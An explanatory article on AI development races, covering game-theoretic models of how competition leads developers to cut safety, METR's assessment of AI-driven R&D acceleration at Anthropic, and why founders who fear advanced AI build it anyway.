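# AI development races: who enters, who leaves and who gains

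## What is an AI development race, and who is in it?

An AI development race is a competition in which being first or ahead in AI capability brings a large advantage, so rivals give up other things they value to move faster. The competitors are frontier developers, which are companies or state projects that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They can give up profit or openness about their methods, but people worry most that they will give up safety, for example by not testing a model before release or by releasing it even though its behaviour looks wrong.

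A competition is a race when most of the prize goes to whoever is ahead. A close second may get almost nothing, whereas in an ordinary market a firm with a slightly worse product earns slightly less. Some people expect such a prize from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The first developer to achieve this might pull away from everyone else. Other people expect only a large, crowded software market.

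### Two couriers

Two bicycle couriers work the same street. A restaurant promises next month's deliveries, worth 100 to either of them, to whoever is faster this week. Each courier can stop at red lights or ride through them. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning the contract. If only one rides through, that courier wins it. Riding through carries a risk of injury, which each courier counts as a loss of 20.

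Each courier does better by riding through, whatever the other does. A courier who rides through gets 80 instead of 50 if the other stops, and 30 instead of 0 if the other rides through. So both ride through and get 30 each, although they would each get 50 if both stopped. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own choice. Both stopping is not an equilibrium, because either courier could gain by riding through instead.

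Game theorists call a game with these payoffs a prisoner's dilemma. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin suggests that the leading American AI companies see their position this way, and that none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. But a company that would gladly slow down once it had that assurance isn't strictly in a prisoner's dilemma. It is in a better position than the couriers, each of whom would cheat a rival who stopped.

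The pedestrians suffer an externality, a harm that one party's action imposes on others who have no say in it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, points out that harm to outsiders can make a race much worse, but that a race can exist without it. Anything one courier does to raise her chance of winning lowers the other's, so together they put too much into winning even when the street is empty. The textbook case is the all-pay auction, where every bidder pays its bid and only the highest bidder gets the prize. With two equal bidders and a prize worth 100, each pays 50 on average in equilibrium, so together they spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth.

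In studying races, Dafoe uses "safety" to mean only the precautions that do not also improve competitive performance. Making a chatbot follow instructions reliably falls outside this definition because it helps the chatbot sell. Competing companies have much less incentive to spend an extra month checking whether a finished model would deceive its developer. A company's total spending on "safety" is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves under pressure, since it would spend some of that money anyway to compete.

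The line between the two kinds of care can move, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a strategy that depends on moving it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls this strategy a "Race to the Top", which means competing at the frontier to induce rivals to copy safer practices. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in it. Where this works, the practice helps a company win staff and is no longer part of Dafoe's neglected remainder. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

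### What competitive pressure does

Dafoe defines competitive pressure as how much a little more investment in winning raises a developer's chance of winning. If $p(x, y)$ is the probability that a developer wins when it invests $x$ in winning and its rival invests $y$, competitive pressure is the slope $\partial p / \partial x$ with $y$ held fixed. If the prize is worth $V$ to the developer, one more unit of investment adds $V \cdot \partial p / \partial x$ to its expected winnings. The developer has reason to keep moving staff, computers and time from other uses into winning until the last unit moved would have been worth as much in its previous use.

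Extra effort adds little to a competitor's chance of winning when the contest is close to a lottery, or when one side is far ahead or far behind. It can add much more when the competitors are nearly level and effort reliably improves performance. Suppose that moving ten people from safety testing to model training raises a company's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent when it is level with its rival, but only from 97 to 97.5 percent when it is far ahead. If the prize is $100 billion, the move is worth $5 billion to the company in the first case and $500 million in the second, even though its values are the same in both.

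Dafoe expects that when competitive pressure rises, some competitors will drop out because they cannot keep up, and those who stay will invest more in winning and less in whatever else they value, wherever the two conflict. This shift in investment is the incentive effect, in which competition makes a given developer take less care than it would alone. Dropping out is part of the selection effect, in which competition changes which developers, leaders and staff are in the race. Selection also works through entry, since a promising race attracts people who would not join a quiet field.

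These effects are easy to confuse because they can produce the same result. Suppose three developers put 30, 20 and 10 percent of their staff on safety, an average of 20, and some years later the average is 10. Every developer may have cut its share by ten points, or the two most careful ones may have left without anyone cutting its share. The average can also stay the same while developers become less careful. If the 10-percent developer runs out of money and leaves, and the other two each cut their shares by five points, the average is still 20.

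So evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other. Detecting the incentive effect requires following the same developer over time as its rivals come closer or fall back, while detecting the selection effect requires comparing the developers that left with those that stayed and those that entered. Dafoe argues that some competitors cannot keep up, but this does not show whether they are the careful ones, which accept only a small added risk of catastrophe for a given gain in the chance of winning, or the reckless ones, which accept a large one. A developer can fall behind because it spent too long on testing, but also because it had too little money or bad management, in which case its exit has little to do with caution.

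Staff changes complicate the comparison further, because they can change how a company behaves. If a company becomes less careful after its most cautious researchers resign, an outsider will record a change of behaviour or a change of personnel, depending on whether they track companies or people.

### The field in December 2026

Martin counts four top American AI companies: Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok), which some outlets now call SpaceXAI. Meta also trains large models. Microsoft and Amazon have teams working on advanced models too, and both hold large investments in Anthropic and OpenAI, so competitors, owners and customers overlap. China's developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose model is Kimi. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, of France.

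On 30 November 2026, Amodei said the American companies were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, a Pittsburgh television station. He was explaining why a six-week delay to his company's next model was a real sacrifice, and that sacrifice looks larger the closer his rivals are. AP attributed the estimate to him and included no separate measurement. The estimate, which doesn't cover Europe, is best read as the view of one well-informed competitor with an interest in how close the race appears.

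Outsiders checking such an estimate mostly have to compare released models, but the leading companies keep better ones in-house. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. A table of public models can therefore be months out of date when someone compiles it, and the lag can differ between companies.

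The ranking of competitors also changes. Google developed much of the underlying technology but started late. According to the technology columnist Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, it then recovered so well that some observers thought it was pulling away, but it had fallen behind again by August 2026.

### How fast the leaders are moving

When AI developers move faster, a lead of the same length represents more progress. If their pace doubles, a six-month lead represents what used to be a year of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best outside evidence on pace. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models.

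Its researchers worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen members of Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI in research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes at length their conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They added that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

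The measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The reviewers compared how fast the score of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the company has not released.

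The estimate is less certain than the headline figure suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this drop could mean either that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years before October 2025, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

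METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train a model, does not explain the acceleration. On thinner evidence, it guesses that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because a faster individual does not make a whole company faster by the same factor.

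All of this concerns tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR later also tested publicly available models on work that requires judgment, and they did much worse on it. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what to research next seems more like these tasks than like a coding benchmark, so a doubling on the index need not mean that everything that goes into building a better model has doubled.

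Anthropic also had the right to redact the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. If those were the reasons, competition is making it harder for the public to see how fast AI development is going.

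One company's acceleration is not enough to show that the leaders are widening their lead over the rest. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers may be speeding up by as much or more, and finding out would require the same inside information about them.

### Is "race" the right word?

Some of the largest technology companies do not act as if there were one decisive prize. The chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have both said publicly that they can accept others leading at the frontier. Siegler describes their aim as directing each customer to the right model at the right time, sometimes a cheap one of their own. If most buyers want a model that is good enough at a reasonable price, coming first is worth little more than coming second, so $V$ in the notation above is small. Extra investment may raise the chance of coming first as much as ever, but a developer has little reason to give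 up safety for a few weeks' advantage. Pressure to cut costs would remain, however, and could also reduce safety budgets.

Siegler reasonably doubts that this settles the matter. Microsoft and Amazon can more easily be relaxed about the frontier because they own large stakes in the companies on it, and both are still trying to build frontier models themselves. Google's changes of fortune are better evidence for the sceptics. It was ahead, fell back, recovered and fell back again, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lead in AI is already decisive.

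The case for a winner-takes-most prize rests largely on a forecast that AI systems will speed up the developer that owns them. A lead in capability would then become a lead in speed, and a small gap could grow even if no one made a mistake. METR found Anthropic partway to that point. Its staff were using AI mainly as an assistant, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at the company described early signs of this.

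A developer that believes the prize is decisive will value winning highly, and in a close contest it will give up more safety to win, even if the forecast is wrong and the market turns out to have room for ten companies. Leaders of frontier developers talk this way about at least some of their rivals. In the essay where he argues for slowing down, Amodei also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

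## Why would careful developers cut safety when they compete?

A developer that fears a catastrophe may still take less care when it has rivals, because precautions slow it down and make it less likely to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model of this trade-off. No team in the model wants a disaster, yet under many conditions every team accepts a substantial risk of one. The report also finds, surprisingly, that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

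### The rules of the model

In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $x$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$ with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, $x - s$, builds its AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

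A team that drops every precaution adds one point to its score, so $\mu$ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. At $\mu = 2$, the strongest possible team is two points ahead of the weakest, twice what any team could gain by dropping every precaution. When $\mu$ is close to 0, ability hardly matters, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take almost no precautions.

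A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the team's enmity. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't mind who wins, while a team with $e = 1$ thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. If all teams choose the same safety level $s$, winning is worth $s$ and losing is worth $(1 - e)s$, a difference of $es$. A team will therefore accept at most $es$ percentage points of extra disaster risk for each percentage point it adds to its chance of winning. Low enmity makes a team careful in the sense defined earlier.

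### How much safety does a team give up?

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. Since all the teams are in the same position, they choose the same safety level $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$.

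Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its score rises by $\varepsilon$, which raises its chance of winning by about $\varepsilon/\mu$, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth $es$ more than losing, so the team gains $es\varepsilon/\mu$. The cut also has a cost. If the team was going to win anyway, which happens with probability $1/n$, its AI is now more dangerous by $\varepsilon$, so the expected loss is $\varepsilon/n$. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

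$$\frac{es\,\varepsilon}{\mu} = \frac{\varepsilon}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, the teams choose full safety, because $s$ can't go above 1. The number of teams affects only the harm a team expects from cutting its own safety, not the benefit. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it will probably never suffer from its own carelessness. With $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, two teams choose $s = 1$ and run no risk of disaster, while five teams choose $s = 0.4$ and run a 60 percent risk.

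With private information, each team knows its own capability but only the range of its rivals'. The equilibrium is then

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{en - e + 1},$$

up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with $e = 1$, this comes to $s = x/2$. A weak team with a capability of 0.4 takes a safety level of 0.2, and a strong one with 1.8 takes 0.9. To get the overall risk, one averages $1 - s(x)$ over the capabilities that the winner might have. While $\mu$ is no greater than $en - e + 1$, this gives

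$$1 - \frac{n\mu}{(n+1)(en-e+1)}.$$

At $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, the result is $1 - 4/6$, or 33 percent, for two teams and $1 - 10/30$, or 67 percent, for five.

With public information, every team knows the others' capabilities, and the outcome depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the best team and the runner-up. Suppose $e = 1$, the gap is 0.3 and both teams start at full safety. The runner-up can overtake the leader by cutting its safety to just under 0.7. The leader can respond by cutting its own safety, and the two can keep undercutting each other until the runner-up's safety reaches zero. At that point the leader's safety is 0.3, and there is a 70 percent chance of disaster.

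With lower enmity the undercutting stops sooner. To draw level with a leader whose safety is $s$, the runner-up must go down to $s - \Delta$. It would rather let the leader win once $(1 - e)s$ is at least as much as $s - \Delta$, which means once $s$ is no more than $\Delta/e$. So the leader chooses $\Delta/e$, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as $e$. Averaging over all possible gaps, for $\mu$ of at least $e$, gives a disaster risk of

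$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)} + \frac{(\mu - e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^n}.$$

For two teams at $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, this is $1 - 2/3 + 1/12$, or 42 percent. The table gives the results of all three formulas at $\mu = 2$, for full and half enmity.

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
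| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Nobody has measured $\mu$ or $e$ for AI, so none of these figures is a forecast. But the bottom row shows why careful developers would cut safety. At $e = 0.5$, every team thinks a rival's safe success is half as good as its own and far better than a disaster, yet five such teams run about a 45 percent risk of disaster once they know their own capabilities.

As with the two couriers, everyone would do better if they could all commit to full safety. Two teams with $e = 1$ would then have an expected payoff of 0.5 each, compared with 0.29 under public information.

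### Why knowing more raises the risk

Suppose one of two teams with $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$ learns that its capability is exactly 1, the middle of the range. Its chance of winning is still one half, so the expected loss from a cut in safety is the same as before. But the cut now raises its chance of winning by more. When the teams knew nothing, they chose the same safety level, so their scores ranged over two points. When each team sets its safety at half its capability, a stronger team's extra precautions cancel half of its advantage, so scores range over only one point. A small cut is then twice as likely to put a team ahead of its rival, so the team halves its safety from 1 to 0.5.

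Weaker teams cut safety more. A team with a capability of 0.4 wins only one race in five, so it rarely suffers from its own carelessness.

When information is public, each team knows exactly how close its rival is. With two teams at these settings, the gap is less than one point in three out of four races, and the risk in those races averages 56 percent. In the remaining quarter, the leader is far enough ahead to take every precaution, but that doesn't make up for the danger in the close races.

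The difference between private and public information grows when ability matters more (higher $\mu$). With private information, a race is risky only if the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak, and the probability of that falls in proportion to $1/\mu^n$. With public information, a race is risky whenever the top two teams are close in ability, and the probability of that falls only in proportion to $1/\mu$. At $\mu = 10$, two teams with $e = 1$ run a risk of 1.3 percent with private information and 9.7 percent with public information.

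In this model, public information can lower the risk when ability and enmity both matter little. Two teams with $\mu = 1$ and $e = 0.5$ run a risk of 56 percent with private information and 42 percent with public information. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend sharing information in such cases and keeping it secret when either ability or enmity matters a lot. They add that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

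With five teams and full enmity, going from no information to public information adds only 7 percentage points to the risk. Going from two teams to five adds between 25 and 60. More teams always mean more risk if capabilities are unknown to everyone or known to everyone. If information is private and $\mu$ is high, more teams mean less risk, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

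Economists still disagree about how the number of competitors affects safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, uses different assumptions and finds that two competitors are the worst case.

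### Racing does not change the winner

The most capable team wins in all three versions of the model. When no team knows any team's capability, all teams cut safety by the same amount, so their order stays the same. When each team knows only its own capability, a stronger team takes more precautions than a weaker one, but never enough to lose its lead. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader cuts just enough to stay in front. In every case, the same team would have won if everyone had taken full precautions, so the teams gain nothing by cutting safety.

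With private information, the weakest teams take the most risk, and they are the least likely to win. Teams with a capability of at least $en - e + 1$ take no risk. For two teams with $e = 1$, that threshold is 2. If $\mu = 4$, only the weaker half of possible teams cut safety, and the risk of disaster is 8 percent. But if $\mu = 2$, the threshold is at the top of the range, so nearly every team takes some risk. With five teams the threshold rises to 5, and at $\mu = 2$ even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.4.

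Every team in this model has the same values and none ever leaves, so reckless developers can't drive out careful ones. All the danger therefore comes from the incentive effect. A team takes risks because of its position in the race, and a weak team would become careful if it became strong.

### When a small lead is not decisive

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score wins for certain, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They model two states racing for a dangerous military technology, which could be an AI system. If the states' scores are $k_i$ and $k_j$, state $i$ wins with probability

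$$\frac{\exp(mk_i)}{\exp(mk_i) + \exp(mk_j)}.$$

The number $m$, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead improves a team's chance of winning. At $m = 0$, each team has a 50 percent chance regardless of who leads. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning at $m = 1$, 77 percent at $m = 6$ and 98 percent at $m = 20$. As $m$ grows without limit, the model approaches the two-team version of the 2013 model.

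Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness ($m$) is high. In their simulated example, with $\mu = 1.44$ and enmity of 0.9, the threshold is about $m = 6$. Below that, the risk is lower if each state can see how capable the other is.

Suppose two states know they are exactly level, and $e = 1$. If one of them cuts its safety by $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $m\varepsilon/4$, which raises its expected payoff by $sm\varepsilon/4$. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by $\varepsilon/2$, because it would have won half the time anyway. The gain and loss are equal when $s = 2/m$. Both states therefore choose a safety level of 0.1 at $m = 20$ and 0.5 at $m = 4$, and they take full precautions at $m = 2$. These level races cause most of the danger under public information, and they quickly become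 safer as luck plays a larger part.

Luck can also raise the risk of disaster, because it sometimes lets the weaker and less careful state win. Suppose one state is a full point ahead and both know it. In a perfectly decisive race, the leader takes every precaution and always wins, so there is no risk. At $m = 4$, the leader still takes every precaution, but its rival chooses a safety level of only 0.32 and wins 22 percent of the time, so the risk is about 15 percent. This increase is smaller than the drop from 100 percent to 50 when the states are level.

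States with private information respond more slowly to a fall in decisiveness. A state that doesn't know its rival's capability has to allow for every possible gap, and most of those gaps are wide. When a race is highly decisive and the gap is wide, a slight fall in decisiveness barely changes anyone's chance of winning, so the state has little reason to change its safety level. Weak states also keep cutting safety because they don't know they are hopelessly behind. As decisiveness ($m$) falls, risk drops faster with public information than with private information, and below some level of $m$ public information is safer. When $m$ is close to 0, cutting safety achieves almost nothing, so states take full precautions with either kind of information.

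The revision keeps part of the 2013 result. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states that don't know even their own capability are never worse off than states with private information. With the $\mu$ and enmity used in their simulated example, the 2013 formulas also give a risk of about 49 percent for a perfectly decisive race, whether information is private or public. The harm from publicity therefore depends on ability and enmity as well as on decisiveness.

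Emery-Xu and colleagues also give historical examples. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and it built its own in a hurry. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race might not have happened if Soviet capabilities had been public. In the space race, by contrast, the public launch of Sputnik showed that the rivals were close, and the United States sped up. These cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. The researchers chose them as illustrations, the missile race resulted from a Soviet bluff rather than secrecy alone, and building more missiles doesn't show that a country built them carelessly.

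It is hard to say how decisive a lead in AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a lead to be highly decisive when a technology is a new version of an existing one, because developers then know how to turn resources into results. Training a larger version of a model that already works fits that description. But Google has repeatedly lost its lead, which suggests that leads in AI are less decisive. Developers act on what they believe, however, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can raise the risk. Even if a race is highly decisive, secrecy may not make it safer overall. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden capabilities make a mutual slowdown harder to sustain.

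### What the models leave out

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because several companies release powerful models at about the same time. Emery-Xu and colleagues also count the loser's precautions and find that both sides then take less care. Each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it relies more on the other's. With $\mu = 2$, $e = 1$ and two states that have no information, a perfectly decisive race carries no risk if only the winner's precautions count. If both sides' precautions count equally, each state chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50 percent.

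Armstrong and colleagues also assume that all teams have the same values. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption too, by letting some states mind a disaster more than others. They expect democracies to mind more than autocracies, and they find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. If the same holds for companies, a careful developer may cut safety because it thinks its rivals are reckless, even if it is as worried about a catastrophe as before.

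In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once and can't change it when a rival pulls ahead or a test goes badly, and being behind makes a team more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses states that can wait and watch each other, and finds that being behind can make a state hold back. If the states are only moderately hostile, or if the one behind isn't very capable, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

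Finally, the set of teams is fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their model and note that a state's best choice might be to stay out, as most states have done with nuclear weapons. Under the 2013 formulas, a team can do better by leaving. Take five teams with no information, $\mu = 2$ and $e = 0.5$. They choose a safety level of 0.8, and each has an expected payoff of 0.48. If one of them could leave and the others saw it go, the remaining four would choose full safety. The team that left would get 0.5, the value it places on a rival's safe success, which is slightly more than its expected payoff in the race.

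## Why do people who fear advanced AI help to build it?

In the models above, the teams are already in the race when it starts. Real frontier developers began with people who decided to join, and several of those people had already said that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Most of them gave much the same reason for building it. They thought others would build it anyway, and they didn't trust those others to do it well.

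### Five companies and their founders

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In an interview the following year, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. Few people were openly trying to build general AI at the time, so the founders had no leading developer to distrust. Their stated scientific aim was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Fear seems to have influenced the terms on which they sold DeepMind more than their decision to start it. When Google bought the company in 2014, they reportedly asked for an ethics board to oversee the technology.

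OpenAI was founded largely in response to Google. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who became its chief executive, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May he told Elon Musk by email that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They launched OpenAI with others that December, as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise the money it needed for computing power.

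Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with a group of colleagues at the end of 2020, and they founded Anthropic. He gave his reasons in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. His group had noticed that models kept improving as they got more computing power and data. The models they measured cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, and they forecast that the trend would continue for models costing up to $10 billion. Amodei thought OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted this forecast but didn't take seriously the need to build such powerful and unpredictable systems the right way. He declined to give details.

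Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and registered xAI the same month. When he presented the company in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. He distrusted both Google and OpenAI, and claimed that an AI built to seek the truth would be safer than theirs.

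Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Sutskever had voted the previous November to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, though the founders named no rival in their founding statement. They feared that commercial pressure would distort the work, so they planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. They also planned to advance capabilities as fast as they could while keeping safety ahead.

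Three of these companies grew at least partly out of distrust of OpenAI, which had grown out of distrust of Google. Altman's email is better evidence of motive than most of the other statements, because he didn't write it for the public and it came out only through a later lawsuit. The other founders were mostly addressing recruits, investors or officials. But Altman was also trying to win over Musk, who was known to worry about AI.

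### Money, science and the wish to lead

Fear of AI can explain why someone works on safety, but founding a company that sells AI usually takes other motives too. One of Amodei's is scientific. In a Big Technology profile, he describes his father's death from a rare illness in 2006. Within four years, a new treatment had turned that illness from 50 percent fatal to 95 percent curable. Amodei moved from physics to biology, decided that biology was too complex for human researchers alone, and came to see AI as the only technology that could give them enough help. Someone who reasons this way wants to build AI even if nobody else is going to, because more people die with every year of delay.

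The sums involved are now very large. Anthropic published a prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the company's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and that the market expected a valuation of up to $2 trillion. The prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, 42 times, but in it Anthropic also warns that it may not achieve that purpose.

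Public shareholders will have no say in how Anthropic is run. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders can run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust that is supposed to guard its mission. Founders would choose this arrangement whether they wanted to protect a mission from investors or simply to stay in charge.

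Critics disagree about how much of the stated fear is real. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win regulation that would favour the company. Albergotti (2025), who reported the accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their fear. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that he is winning the race he wants to slow down.

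To tell these motives apart, we have to look for choices where they would lead to different actions. Anthropic funded a team to study the inner workings of its models for about four years, and Amodei says the work had no commercial value in that time. A company that cared only about money would probably have spent less on it. But the evidence is ambiguous, because a reputation for such work also attracts researchers. Even if the founders were sincere, they were right to build advanced AI only if their argument is sound.

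### "Someone will build it, so better us"

The argument has four premises:

1. Someone will build advanced AI whether or not we do.
2. How dangerous it is depends on who builds it.
3. We would build it more safely than our rivals.
4. Our joining the race would not add more danger than our own care removes.

Events since 2020 partly support the claim that someone will build advanced AI anyway. Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months, partly because it didn't want to start a race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. But the claim is partly self-fulfilling. If every developer continues because it expects the others to continue, the expectation comes true without any of them testing whether the others would stop. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei says flatly that others will go ahead and then rules out trying to do much about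 it. The claim also leaves out timing. Even if someone will eventually build advanced AI, a company that brings the date forward by two years leaves two fewer years for safety research.

Amodei defends the second premise by arguing that the chance of disaster isn't fixed, because developers decide how carefully to train a model, what safeguards to add and whether to hold it back. These choices plainly affect the risk of misuse, since a developer can make a model refuse to help with a weapon. It is less certain how much they affect the risk of losing control of AI. If nobody knows how to make a highly capable system safe, a well-run company may fail in much the same way as a badly run one. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that he has seen no explanation of why Amodei believes it can be, or of how the company would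 find out if it couldn't.

The founders can't all be right that they are safer than their rivals. Musk and Altman started OpenAI as the responsible alternative to Google, and five years later some of its senior staff thought OpenAI needed one too. When founders start a company, they can only guess how careful it will be once it is competing. The incentive effect described in the previous section applies to them as much as to anyone.

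The fourth premise is the hardest to test. Suppose that the existing developers would cause a catastrophe with probability $r$. A newcomer has a chance $q$ of winning the race and would cause a catastrophe with probability $s$ if it won. Its arrival puts pressure on the others, which raises their risk by $\Delta$. The newcomer then lowers the overall risk only if

$$q(r - s) > (1 - q)\Delta.$$

With invented figures of 30 percent for $r$, 20 percent for $s$ and 25 percent for $q$, the newcomer's extra care lowers the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points, because it cuts the risk by 10 points in one case out of four. But if its arrival raises its rivals' risk by more than about 3.3 points, the newcomer makes the world more dangerous, even though it is the safest company in the field.

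Nobody seems to have measured $\Delta$ for any AI company. A new company can speed up the others by attracting investors to the field, publishing useful methods or showing customers what is possible. It can also slow them down by hiring their best people, as Anthropic did to OpenAI. Theory doesn't settle the sign of $\Delta$ either, because in the 2013 model, adding competitors raises the risk of disaster in some settings and lowers it in others. We wouldn't learn much from comparing rivals before and after a company enters, because new companies tend to appear when the technology is improving quickly, which would speed everyone up anyway.

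A company run by people who fear advanced AI may also make building it look acceptable. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, argues that if Anthropic is building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Nobody has measured this effect either, but it would be stronger for a company known for its caution than for a reckless one.

### The version about China

Many American developers argue that if they don't build advanced AI, China will. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In an interview with ChinaTalk after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he argued that if the two countries are level, neither has a reason to slow down without very strong evidence of danger, and a country that slows down alone will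 fall behind. He therefore wants to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could spend six months making its own systems safe.

This argument supports keeping a national lead, but it doesn't show that American companies need to race each other. Amodei himself says that one law can bind all the Western companies, whereas nothing comparable binds the United States and China. A law that slowed every American company by six months would leave their order unchanged and, on his figures, would still leave the country 18 months ahead. The case for such a law is weaker if the lead is smaller. Amodei estimated in November 2026 that the lead was rarely more than six to twelve months, so a six-month delay would use up at least half of it. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, and that the United States has other ways to hold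 China back.

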